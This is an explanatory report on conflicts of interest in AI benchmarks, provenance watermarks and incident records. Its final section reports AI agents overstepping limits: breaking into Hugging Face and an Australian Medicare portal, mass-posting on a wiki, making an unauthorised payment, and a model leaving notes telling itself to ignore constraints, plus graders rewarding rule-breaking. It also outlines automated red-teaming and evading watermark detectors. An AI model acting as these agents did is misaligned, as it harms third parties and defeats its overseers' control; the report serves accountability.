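Suppose every version of model A has a true score of 1200, but each measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of ten points. About 95% of measurements then fall within 20 points of the true score, a margin close to the ones Cohere received. Model B is better, with a true score of 1210, but its maker tests only one version.

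| Versions of A tested | Average best score for A | Chance that A's best score beats B's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 | 24% |
| 10 | 1215 | 68% |
| 27 | 1220 | 81% |
| 50 | 1222 | 87% |

With 27 versions, the weaker model scores higher about four times in five, even though all versions of A are equally good. On average, the best score is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for ten tests and 2.0 for 27.

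Collecting new votes on the winning version reduces the error. If Arena collects as many new votes as it did during testing and counts both groups equally, the expected inflation falls from 20 points to 10. If it counts only the new votes, the expected inflation falls to zero.

Cohere tried a minimal version of this strategy by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. It also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

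#### LMArena's reply

Arena disputed the size of the effect and the charge of favouritism. It calculated that testing 50 versions would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would fade as new votes arrived. It also objected that Singh and colleagues had arbitrarily chosen the spread of scores in their simulation.

The objection has merit. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, but under the same assumptions, more versions can't produce a smaller gain. The gain also depends heavily on the spread of scores. By the formula above, Arena's 11 points imply a standard deviation of about five, while a 50-point gain from 20 versions implies about 27.

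A large spread is plausible if the versions differ in quality, as they did in the simulation. In that case, part of the gain comes from choosing a version that voters do prefer, and fresh votes won't remove it. Arena considers this a benefit because the test has helped a developer find its best model. But a model that voters like more may not be more accurate or safer.

Arena also pointed out, fairly, that the margins of error for Cohere's identical models overlapped, so the difference in their scores was not evidence that the system had measured them wrongly. But a company that publishes only its highest score benefits from this ordinary noise.

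The disagreement over open models' share of the data is mostly about which models count as open. Arena disputed an estimate that open models received 8.8% of the data and said the true share was 40.9%. Singh and colleagues give 8.9% for fully open-source models and a further 29.7% for models with published weights that are not fully open-source. The total is 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. The share that went to the four largest recipients is the same whichever figure is used.

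Arena also noted that the experiment didn't measure a gain on the real ranking, because ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes. The doubled win rate is therefore weaker evidence of such a gain, although ArenaHard's results closely track Arena's. In response to the charge of favouritism, Arena said any developer could test private versions if capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024. It had helped Cohere to test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Still, a university group that can afford to train only one model benefits less from this policy.

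LMArena responded to criticism about cherry-picking by saying that it published only the score of the model a company released. The programmer Simon Willison found this response disappointing because a company could still choose which model to release after seeing all its private scores.

#### Meta's Llama 4 entry

In April 2025, Meta entered LMArena's ranking with a Llama 4 model that it had customised to please human voters, but released a different version to the public. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head comparisons and added the public version to the ranking.

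Branford and Kraft recount that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests. This is the strongest evidence of misuse in any of these cases, but it concerns a company being tested, and LMArena responded by correcting the ranking.

#### Current policy and funding

Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena labels the score of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that wants an unreleased model ranked must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and a log of changes to its method.

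Developers can still test several private versions, see the results and withdraw a model before it goes public. Arena has not adopted the recommendations to publish every private score and to set a fixed limit on the number of versions, the two that would most directly prevent cherry-picking. It still gives developers the conversations from their private tests. Its explanation of how often each model appears has become less specific. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, mentioned extra exposure for new and leading models, while the newer text allows adjustments for "overall user experience" without naming who benefits.

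According to *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* (Roof and Drew), Arena raised $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and its customers included OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. The $200 million round in October brought its total funding to at least $450 million. AI companies routinely cite their Arena ranks when they launch models, as The Next Web (2026) noted, so Arena's paying customers have a direct interest in its public results.

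The study showed that some companies had more private testing and access to data than others, though the effect on the rankings is still disputed. It did not show that Arena altered votes or scores for a customer.

### Promptfoo

Promptfoo automates attacks on a company's AI application, a kind of testing that security specialists call red-teaming. It sends messages to the application as a user or an intruder might, and tries to make it leak data, ignore its safety rules or obey hostile instructions hidden in a document. When an attack succeeds, the software records it, analyses why it worked and tries a refined version.

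When OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo, teams at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies were using the tool. Many presumably used the free version, since Promptfoo had reported only about 30 Fortune 500 customers for its paid platform the previous summer. Its users included Anthropic and teams at Google, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*.

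OpenAI wanted the technology for Frontier, its platform for AI agents that work inside other companies. These agents may have access to customer records and internal software, so a successful attack can do more damage than a bad answer from a chatbot. Anthropic had launched its own security tool the month before, so OpenAI was buying a product that its competitors used in a market where it also competed with them.

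OpenAI and the founders promised to keep the tool open source. The code repository still carried the MIT licence in April, but one month is too short to test that promise or the founders' pledge to support competitors' models.

OpenAI could keep the licence open and still favour its own products. It might offer new attacks to Frontier customers first, or take longer to support a new Claude model than a new GPT model. Outsiders can look for signs of this because Promptfoo develops its free version in public. They can compare each competing model's release date with the date the tool first supports it, and check whether programmers outside OpenAI still get their changes accepted. The purchase itself creates a conflict of interest, but there is no evidence so far of unequal treatment or misuse.

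### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, which OpenAI never owned, tests whether AI models can fix real faults in open-source software. In 2024, OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 of the test's problems, with three reviewers for each, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers across the industry then used the new version to advertise their models' programming ability.

In February 2026, OpenAI advised other AI developers to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One problem required a function with a specific name that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail.

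That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole test. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Small gains near the top were therefore weak evidence of better programming ability.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the problems or solutions. It used GPT-5 to question a version of its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce details that should not have been available to them, including parts of the original fixes. The problems came from public software that many developers train on, so the contamination didn't benefit OpenAI alone.

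But OpenAI had a conflict of interest in giving this advice, because it was asking the industry to abandon a test on which a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.5, held the top score of 80.9%. The evidence of contamination in OpenAI's own model makes a self-serving motive less likely, and other developers could still report their scores.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It later audited that test too, estimated that about 30% of its problems were broken, and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best models' scores on the public part of the test had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's willingness to correct itself counts in its favour, but the episode shows how much influence a large developer has over which tests the industry uses, even when it owns none of them.

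### Scale AI and the SEAL leaderboards

SWE-bench Pro came from Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers and also tests their models. Scale's SEAL leaderboards rank models from competing companies, partly with questions that Scale keeps private.

In June 2025, Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale for about $14.3 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its work on advanced AI. Meta's shares reportedly carried no voting rights, so the deal did not give it formal control of the leaderboards. But Meta would share in Scale's profits, and Scale would continue to rank Meta's models against competitors' models.

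OpenAI and Google reportedly reduced their work with Scale soon after the deal, without waiting for evidence of misuse. They were probably most worried about the data business, where a supplier can learn what a developer is training its next model to do. Developers could have the same worry about tests of unreleased models. No public evidence has emerged that Meta saw private SEAL questions or influenced a ranking, so this case involves only a conflict of interest.

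### Can a test be unfair if nobody cheats?

Branford and Kraft think looking for individual wrongdoing misses much of the problem. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's concept of "structural injustice", harm that arises when many people follow normal, individually defensible practices. They argue that AI tests can harm smaller laboratories and poorly represented users in this way, because well-funded companies get most of the prestige and then more influence over what the field measures next.

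The way Arena's data was divided among companies fits this description well. Showing visitors the best models improves their experience, retiring old models keeps the ranking manageable, and developers have good reasons to test several versions before a launch. Together, these practices sent most of the data to a few large companies. The visitors who supplied the questions and votes were unpaid, although they could use the models for free.

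A test's content can also favour some groups unintentionally. Branford and Kraft cite an earlier study of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which contained too many questions about men and Western places. A developer that trains for a high score on such a test has less reason to improve its model's knowledge of other people and places. Branford and Kraft also cite a review of 445 tests of language models, more than half of which either relied on a disputed definition of what they measured or lacked one.

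Their account is less convincing as a prediction of who will win. OpenAI had privileged access to FrontierMath, but Anthropic still overtook it on the hardest problems. However, Anthropic is also a very large company, so its success is weak evidence about the prospects of a university group or a small start-up.

The argument about structure affects the choice of remedy. Punishing Meta for its Llama 4 entry would not change who receives Arena's data. Two rules that would change it are a public limit on private versions and equal access for every developer to users' questions.

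## Who controls the systems that show where media came from?

AI developers share labelling systems as well as tests. OpenAI, for example, attaches C2PA records to its images and marks them with SynthID, a watermark owned by its competitor Google. A committee of companies governs C2PA, while Google alone governs SynthID. Because the two techniques work differently, they give their stewards different kinds of power.

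### How C2PA's signed records work

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street and later brightens it in an editing program. If the camera and the program both support C2PA, they build up a record of the picture in steps. The account below draws on *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a technical review by the World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group.

1. The camera writes *assertions*, which are separate statements about the file. They may include the camera's model, the time and the place.
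2. The camera calculates a hash of the picture, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed the picture. The hash ties the record to this particular file.
3. The camera gathers the assertions into a *claim* and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the *signature* with a matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it.
4. A *certificate* shows whose key it is. The camera's maker gets one from a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the maker's identity.
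5. The editing program adds its own assertions about the change in brightness and signs a new claim.
6. A newspaper's software recalculates the hash, checks the signatures and looks for the certificate's issuer on a *trust list*.

If someone has altered the picture since the last signature, the hash no longer matches and the software reports a problem. If the hash and signatures are correct but the issuer isn't on the list, the software doesn't recognise the signer, even though the record is intact and the signer may be honest.

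A valid record doesn't prove that a picture shows what it seems to show. A camera that photographs a printed AI image will correctly sign the result as a photograph. Anyone can strip the record from a file, so a missing record proves very little.

Nobody needs C2PA's permission to read a record or check a signature. C2PA's power comes from writing the specification and keeping the trust list.

### Who writes C2PA's rules?

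Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded C2PA in 2021. Its charter of 29 October 2025, which forms part of the Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025), sets up three levels of membership:

| Level | Annual fee | Working groups | Steering committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering member | $35,000 | Any, with a vote | Takes part |
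| General member | $5,000 | Any, with a vote | No |
| Contributor | None | Those the committee chooses, without a vote when consensus fails | No |

Steering and general members must also join the Linux Foundation. The steering fee is trivial for Microsoft, but a local newspaper or a start-up that makes a camera app may not be able to justify it.

A working group drafts each specification. At least 30 days after the group approves a draft, the steering committee decides whether to make it final. The committee first looks for consensus, which the charter defines as general agreement without sustained opposition. The chairperson judges whether the committee has reached it.

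If members can't reach consensus, at least 75% of all active voting members must agree. A member counts as active if it has taken part in at least one meeting, vote or similar activity in the past three months. A company and its subsidiaries share one vote.

A proposal needs yes votes from 75% of the committee's active members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If the committee had 12 active members, nine would have to vote yes, and any four could block a proposal. OpenAI, Adobe and Microsoft all sit on the committee and offer image generators. In a committee of that size, they would need one more vote to block a rule they found expensive and six more to pass one they wanted.

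This voting rule therefore protects outsiders fairly well against a single company that wants to rewrite the standard, but less well against several large companies that all prefer not to fix a problem.

The committee can also expel a member by a 75% vote of the other members. With 12 active members, nine of the other 11 would have to agree, so a company could keep its place with the support of three others.

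Only steering members can appeal against the committee's decisions, and only over procedural errors. Appeals go to the chairperson, who also leads the committee. Working group participants can also appeal to the steering committee over procedural errors in their own group. A small camera maker that thinks a new requirement unfairly favors large companies can object while the working group is drafting it, but the charter does not let the maker appeal on the substance afterwards.

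Members also need approval before they disclose information that C2PA hasn't published. Outsiders may therefore see a finished rule without learning which companies asked for it or who opposed it.

#### Adobe's role

Adobe has more influence over C2PA than its single vote gives it. In 2019 it started the Content Authenticity Initiative, a wider group that promotes provenance records and runs the community for C2PA's open-source software. Adobe also sells Photoshop, which can write C2PA records, so its engineers meet practical problems early and can bring solutions to C2PA's working groups.

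Adobe would gain if the standard suited Photoshop better than competing editors. But it can't change the specification alone, and the Joint Development Foundation owns the C2PA trademarks. OpenAI, a major AI developer, has had a seat and a vote on the committee since May 2024, when it announced the move in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024).

### What happens to a maker that isn't on the trust list?

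C2PA needs some list of trusted certificate issuers, because anyone can create a certificate that carries a famous camera maker's name. Without a list, checking software couldn't tell the forgery from the real one. Browser makers solve the same problem by choosing which certificate issuers to accept for websites.

For its first few years, C2PA used an interim list of certificates. It stopped adding to that list on 1 January 2026 and now directs companies to an official list under its conformance programme, which opened in June 2025. The programme covers products that create records, products that check them, and certificate authorities.

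Scott Perry, a governance specialist who helped design C2PA's programme for approving products, described the process in a talk summarised in Trust over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025). A company applies, C2PA reviews the product and the systems behind it, and the two sides sign a legal agreement. C2PA then adds the product to its public list. A task force runs the programme, but the steering committee has final authority. Companies that sell cameras, editing software and image generators therefore oversee the approval of their competitors' products.

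The requirements were fairly light at launch. Companies could vouch for their own compliance because C2PA didn't yet have a way to audit them. It opened two of four planned assurance levels, which indicate how well a product protects its keys and records. Perry said C2PA planned to add independent checks, higher levels and fees.

Suppose a two-person company makes a photo app, and its certificate doesn't come from a listed authority. A photo from a large competitor's app will appear as trusted and the small company's won't, even if both apps recorded the same information equally well. A picture desk could set its software to accept the small company's certificate, but most people will never change the default.

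Independent audits would make the list more reliable but harder for small companies to join, because they have fewer sales over which to spread the cost.

The move from the interim list also affects older products. Pictures signed while an interim certificate was valid will still pass under the old rules, and C2PA's checking site shows them with a disclaimer. But when the certificates expire, the products that use them will need new ones. A large company can send an update to millions of cameras, while a small one may no longer support the model.

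C2PA calls the programme "risk-based, transparent and unbiased". It publishes its certificate policy and the list of approved products, so outsiders can see the requirements and which companies met them. They can't tell from the list whether small applicants waited longer or why some failed. There is no documented case of C2PA keeping a maker off the list to protect a member.

### The privacy objection

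The World Privacy Forum found that people who have never applied to join the list can also be affected, because a picture without a record can seem less trustworthy if people come to expect one. A photographer who documents police violence may remove the record to hide the time and place, and the picture may then look suspicious. Some creators want their names on everything they publish, while others could be in danger if identified.

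C2PA has acknowledged much of this. In its study of possible harms, it accepted that people, including governments, could misuse the system and that using the tools "may result in human rights violations". In its specification, C2PA lets users redact some sensitive information and asks product makers to let creators choose whether to take part. It also leaves most statements about a creator's identity to a separate working group outside the core standard.

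The World Privacy Forum thinks these protections may fail in practice. Users can't redact every type of assertion, and C2PA concedes that redacted information may sometimes remain accessible. A product maker could also ignore the guidance and turn the records on by default.

C2PA could respond through its conformance programme by refusing to list products that don't offer a real choice. Perry included privacy and inclusion requirements among the programme's governing documents. World Privacy Forum didn't review the programme, which opened as the Forum's research was ending, so its report doesn't show whether the requirements work. Although the trust list can unfairly exclude a small competitor, C2PA can also use it to make a powerful company protect photographers.

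### How a watermark works, and why the detector needs protection

SynthID's image watermark is embedded in the image itself, so it can survive a screenshot that would lose a C2PA record. According to *SynthID-Image* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, a program called an encoder adds the mark after the AI model has finished the image, and a matching decoder checks for it later. The encoder works however the image was generated, so Google can offer it to competitors that use different models. The mark can also carry a small amount of data, which Google can adapt for different models, users and purposes.

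A simplified watermark shows how a change too small to see can still be detectable. Suppose the secret key assigns +1 or −1 at random to each of a million pixels. The encoder brightens each +1 pixel by a small amount *δ* and darkens each −1 pixel by the same amount. The detector multiplies every pixel's brightness by its +1 or −1 and adds the results.

In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel out. In a marked picture, every pixel contributes an extra *δ*. With *N* pixels whose brightness varies independently with a standard deviation of *σ*, the mark moves the total by this many standard deviations:

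*z* = *δ*√*N* / *σ*

If *δ* is half a brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255, *σ* is 50 and *N* is one million, *z* is 10, which would almost never happen by chance. SynthID uses trained neural networks instead of this fixed pattern, but it also spreads a faint signal over the picture.

Anyone with the key in this example can subtract the pattern to remove the mark. They can also add the pattern to a genuine photograph, so a politician could pass off real evidence of corruption as an AI fake. With C2PA, by contrast, the public key lets people check a signature but not forge one.

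Even without the key, an attacker can use a detector's results to learn how to evade it. The attacker uploads a marked image, changes a few details and tries again, keeping the changes that bring the result closer to "no mark found". Unlimited access makes this easy, especially if the detector gives an exact score. A steward therefore has a good security reason to restrict the detector, but those restrictions also make it harder for outsiders to check the steward's work.

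### What Google controls

By May 2026, OpenAI, Nvidia, Kakao and ElevenLabs had announced they would use SynthID. On 7 October, Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public after more than a year of tests with journalists, researchers and other selected users. Google had marked more than 180 billion images and videos with SynthID since 2023, as well as 240,000 years of audio, according to *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026).

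At the public launch, the detector covered media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, but not ElevenLabs. Google said support for Apple was coming soon. The detector won't flag an image from a company it doesn't cover, even if the image is entirely AI-generated. A positive result also doesn't show whether AI made the whole file or only edited it.

Google's control matters more because the alternatives are narrower. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app recognises only Google's marks and OpenAI's checking site recognises only OpenAI's. A journalist who doesn't know which company's model made an image will therefore probably start with Google's detector. Google told Simons that people can use the detector only by signing in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account.

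The detector's terms also ban bulk checking by software and set daily limits, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). Google deletes each upload after returning the result but keeps a digital fingerprint of it for 24 hours. The ban and daily limits make sense as a defence against attackers, but they also prevent a newspaper from automatically checking every picture it receives.

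Google could delay support for a new competitor or set different detection thresholds for different companies. It could also close the service, as it is doing with Perspective. OpenAI's ability to detect the marks in its old images would then depend on the technology and rights it has under its agreement with Google.

#### How accurate is SynthID?

Google hasn't published accuracy figures for the public detector. Google researchers tested SynthID-O, a version for outside partners, in the October 2025 paper. Under the most damaging image changes they tried, the system detected 99.72% of marked images, at a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked ones. The next best method detected 83.37%.

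How much to trust a positive result also depends on how many of the checked files have a mark. Suppose a newsroom checks 100,000 images with a detector that matches those figures:

| Marked images among the 100,000 | Correct detections | False alarms | Share of positive results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 49,860 | 50 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 997 | 99 | 9% |

In the second case, almost one accusation in 11 would be false, even though the detector is very accurate. Google says false alarms are very rare, so the public detector may use a stricter setting, but a newsroom needs the actual rate to do this calculation properly.

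Outsiders would find the false-alarm rate hard to measure. To be 95% confident that false alarms affect fewer than 0.1% of files, a tester would need to check about 3,000 unmarked files and get no false alarms. At 50 uploads a day, for example, that would take 60 days of manual work. Google can run the same test in minutes, and it could let an independent laboratory do so under supervision without sharing the secret key.

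### Who can check for a text watermark?

Text watermarks hide a pattern in the model's choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a secret key and the preceding few words determine the otherwise random choice between suitable next words. The text still reads normally, but someone with the key can check whether the choices fit the pattern.

In a simplified version, the key labels each possible next word 0 or 1. About half the words in ordinary text are labelled 1, compared with, say, 60% in watermarked text. Over 50 words, the expected excess is five words, or 1.4 standard deviations, which could easily be luck. Over 400 words, it is 40 words, or four standard deviations. Short passages are therefore hard to check. Computer code and mathematics are also hard to check, because the model often has only one correct choice for the next word.

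Anthropic uses a version of a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024, but with its own key. Anthropic can therefore check Claude's text on its own, while Google would need Anthropic's help to do so. The disadvantage is that every company needs a separate detector. T. J. Thomson, a digital media researcher at RMIT University, told Information Age that checking content would remain "piecemeal and fraught" until tools could work across platforms.

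OpenAI developed its own text watermarking method, textGrain. In October 2026 it announced that it would add the watermark to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the European Union, and it let API customers elsewhere turn the watermark on. The detector isn't public. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that researchers and expert organisations must apply for access, and that OpenAI decides each case.

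OpenAI gave the risk of missed watermarks and false positives as its reason, and its test results support this. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of roughly 150 words (200 tokens) and 95% of those of roughly 300 words (400 tokens). Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

Such a steep drop is plausible if each choice depends on several earlier words. For example, in a scheme that uses the four preceding words, a check works only if all five words survive. If someone changes a quarter of the words at random, the chance that all five survive is 0.75<sup>5</sup>, or about 24%.

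At OpenAI's target false-positive rate, a university that checked 10,000 essays written by people could expect about 100 false accusations. That is a good reason to give researchers access first, so they can study the errors before teachers or employers punish anyone. But OpenAI chooses which researchers get access. If it set clear admission criteria and gave reasons for refusals, outsiders could see whether it was excluding likely critics. OpenAI plans to release the technology as open source, which would let outsiders test the method with their own keys even if OpenAI keeps its production key secret.

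| Detector | What it can check | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | Images, video and audio from Google and three partners | Anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, but no bulk checks |
| OpenAI's verification tool | OpenAI's images and audio | The public, and developers through an API |
| OpenAI's text detector | Text with OpenAI's watermark | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves |
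| Anthropic's text detector | Text with Claude's watermark | Eligible organisations, such as regulators, media and independent researchers, and businesses that need it to comply with EU law |

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes an API that shows a developer can allow automated checks of images. But the API helps only with OpenAI's own media, so it can't replace Google's wider detector.

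### How EU law adds to the dependence

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies whose AI systems generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that machines can identify it as AI-generated, as Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026) explains. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, with a transition period for older systems. About 190 organisations have signed the accompanying code of practice, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft.

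The law makes C2PA and SynthID harder to leave, though it doesn't require anyone to use them. Before August, a developer that disliked Google's terms could drop SynthID and sell unmarked images in Europe, but now it needs a replacement first. According to Search Engine Journal, signatories to the code should also test how well their marks resist removal and forgery, and give people a way to check them. A large developer can pay for its own system, as OpenAI did for text. A start-up is more likely to adopt an existing one and accept the steward's terms.

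The effects can reach beyond Europe. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it can't yet reliably limit the watermark to one region. United Nations University points out that the law doesn't require worldwide marking. OpenAI turned on its watermark only in the EU, which shows that a regional approach is possible for at least some products.

But the same rules limit what a steward can keep to itself. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company's list of organisations that can use its detector follows its commitments under the code. Without such a duty, a developer might have little reason to offer a detector at all. In 2024, OpenAI had a text detector that it chose not to release. Van der Watt's *OpenAI hesitant to release accurate ChatGPT text detector* reported that an internal survey had found the detector would put off nearly a third of ChatGPT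 users. The survey shows that OpenAI had a conflict of interest, but it doesn't prove that commercial concerns decided the matter, because OpenAI also worried that people would get around the watermark.

### Has anyone misused these systems?

There is no documented case of Google using SynthID to harm a competitor. The known failures have more ordinary explanations. For example, Constantin mentions a Reuters finding from July that Meta's separate checking tool missed some of Meta's own AI images after they were cropped. That is a weakness in the tool, and it made Meta look worse.

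The lack of proven misuse is only moderately reassuring, because outsiders have had little chance to look for it. Google opened the detector to the public only in October 2026, and the terms of use prohibit the most useful tests. One such test would check whether Google's images escape detection more often than OpenAI's. An auditor could make 1,000 images with each company's generator, crop and compress them in the same way, and upload them. If the detector found 95% of OpenAI's images but only 90% of Google's, the gap would be more than four standard deviations, which is too large to attribute to chance.

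The auditor would then need to find the cause, since OpenAI might apply a stronger mark. Google could help by giving the auditor each company's detection thresholds and a log of changes to them. It could also exempt approved auditors from the ban on bulk checks. This exemption would do little to help attackers if the auditors kept their results confidential until Google had fixed any security flaws.

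## Who should keep the records of AI incidents?

Outsiders depend on whoever recorded an AI incident, because they can't rerun it as they can rerun a safety test or try another picture in a watermark detector. When an AI agent misbehaves inside a developer's own systems, the developer may hold the only evidence and could then shape the record before anyone else knows about the incident.

### What does a record-keeper decide?

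Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets into a hospital's booking system, copies some staff rosters and stops. No patient is harmed.

Whether the hospital case counts as an incident depends on the definition. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes AI incidents, which have led to harm, from AI hazards, which plausibly could have. A record limited to serious harm would leave out the hospital case, and that limit would benefit a developer whose most embarrassing failures are near misses.

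The keeper also decides who may report. If it accepts reports only from the developer's managers, the engineer who noticed the problem and the hospital's staff cannot file one. Someone must then verify the report. A developer that checks its own case can blame the hospital's weak security and rate the event as minor.

The developer can also choose what to publish and when. It can leave out the model's name, so that customers don't learn whether they are using it, or hold the report until after a product launch. It may have good reasons for both. Publishing too early, for example, could show attackers a weakness that the hospital hasn't yet fixed.

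Selective publication also makes companies hard to compare. Suppose developer A has 20 incidents in a year and publishes 18, while developer B has 60 and publishes 6. A reader who counts the published cases will think A had three times as many incidents as B, when the reverse is true. An honest developer can therefore lose customers to a secretive one, unless both have to follow the same reporting rules.

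### Who keeps today's records?

| Record | Who runs it | Who pays | Who fills it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit | Grants and corporate sponsors | Anyone may submit a report; editors decide what to include | The entries and their sources |
| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | OECD | Mainly governments | Software that collects and sorts news articles | The entries and their sources |
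| Frontier Model Forum's information sharing | The Forum, an industry nonprofit | Member companies | Member companies | General descriptions |
| OpenAI's misalignment reports | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | The cases OpenAI chooses to publish |

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor are independent of the developers, but both rely mostly on news reports, so neither can record a failure that nobody outside the company has heard about. The database's human editors can tell a new incident from a new article about an old one. The OECD's software can cover far more articles but is more likely to sort them wrongly.

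Developers publish some of what they see. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists seven reports OpenAI published between February 2024 and June 2025 about people it had caught misusing its models, for example in covert influence operations. OpenAI didn't adopt a regular procedure for disclosing misconduct by the models themselves until September 2026.

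### What do OpenAI's disclosures give and withhold?

Two incidents embarrassed OpenAI before it introduced the new procedure. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had learned of the attack from Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026). In early September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a German wiki that hardly anyone had edited for a decade. The researchers had rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

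OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the wiki incident. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known for weeks. OpenAI blamed the lack of a systematic approach to reporting. The delay could be due to disorganisation or a wish to avoid bad publicity, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

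*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the procedure that followed. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff then review it. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve other organisations, take longer. An employee who thinks a case should be public can appeal to senior leaders, but not to anyone outside the company.

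By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases, with details that no journalist could have found. For instance, OpenAI found 27 notes in which a model in training told its future self to ignore its normal constraints. In another case, a model questioned whether it had permission to make a payment, then made it without authorisation, using a cryptocurrency wallet it had found in public.

Some details also help outsiders understand the causes. One agent got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. An automated grader then marked some of its answers correct and others incorrect, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). If training rewards an answer that a model obtained by breaking the rules, the model may break them again. Competitors can check their own graders for the same fault.

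But the report didn't name the government, and OpenAI didn't immediately answer Forlini's question about it. OpenAI also decides which cases to call critical. The procedure is voluntary, so the company can withhold a case, as Forlini noted in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026).

The number 19 is a poor measure of how many organisations these failures affected. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). A single case can involve many organisations, and some notices may concern trivial contact. Without a full list, outsiders can't tell whether the published cases are typical or the least damaging ones.

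Some of the delay came from late discovery rather than reluctance to publish. The four cases that OpenAI added in October had all happened in June, but it discovered three of them only in August or September. For those three, better monitoring would have helped more than a stricter disclosure rule. OpenAI says it now monitors all its training and evaluation traffic for misconduct, and the most recent of the 19 cases, from 6 October, appeared within ten days.

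#### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The timeline below comes from Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) and from emails and messages released to parliament, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

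| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
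| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, and the national cyber security centre receives a report | 88 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI took 54 days to record the breach, partly because its monitoring failed. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI could have sent a short warning while it investigated. Albanese criticised both the delay and the use of a general mailbox. The mailbox was for security tips from the public, but nobody there had reason to expect a message about an AI developer's own agent.

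A duty to report works only if the recipient is ready to read the reports, and the government was slow too. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

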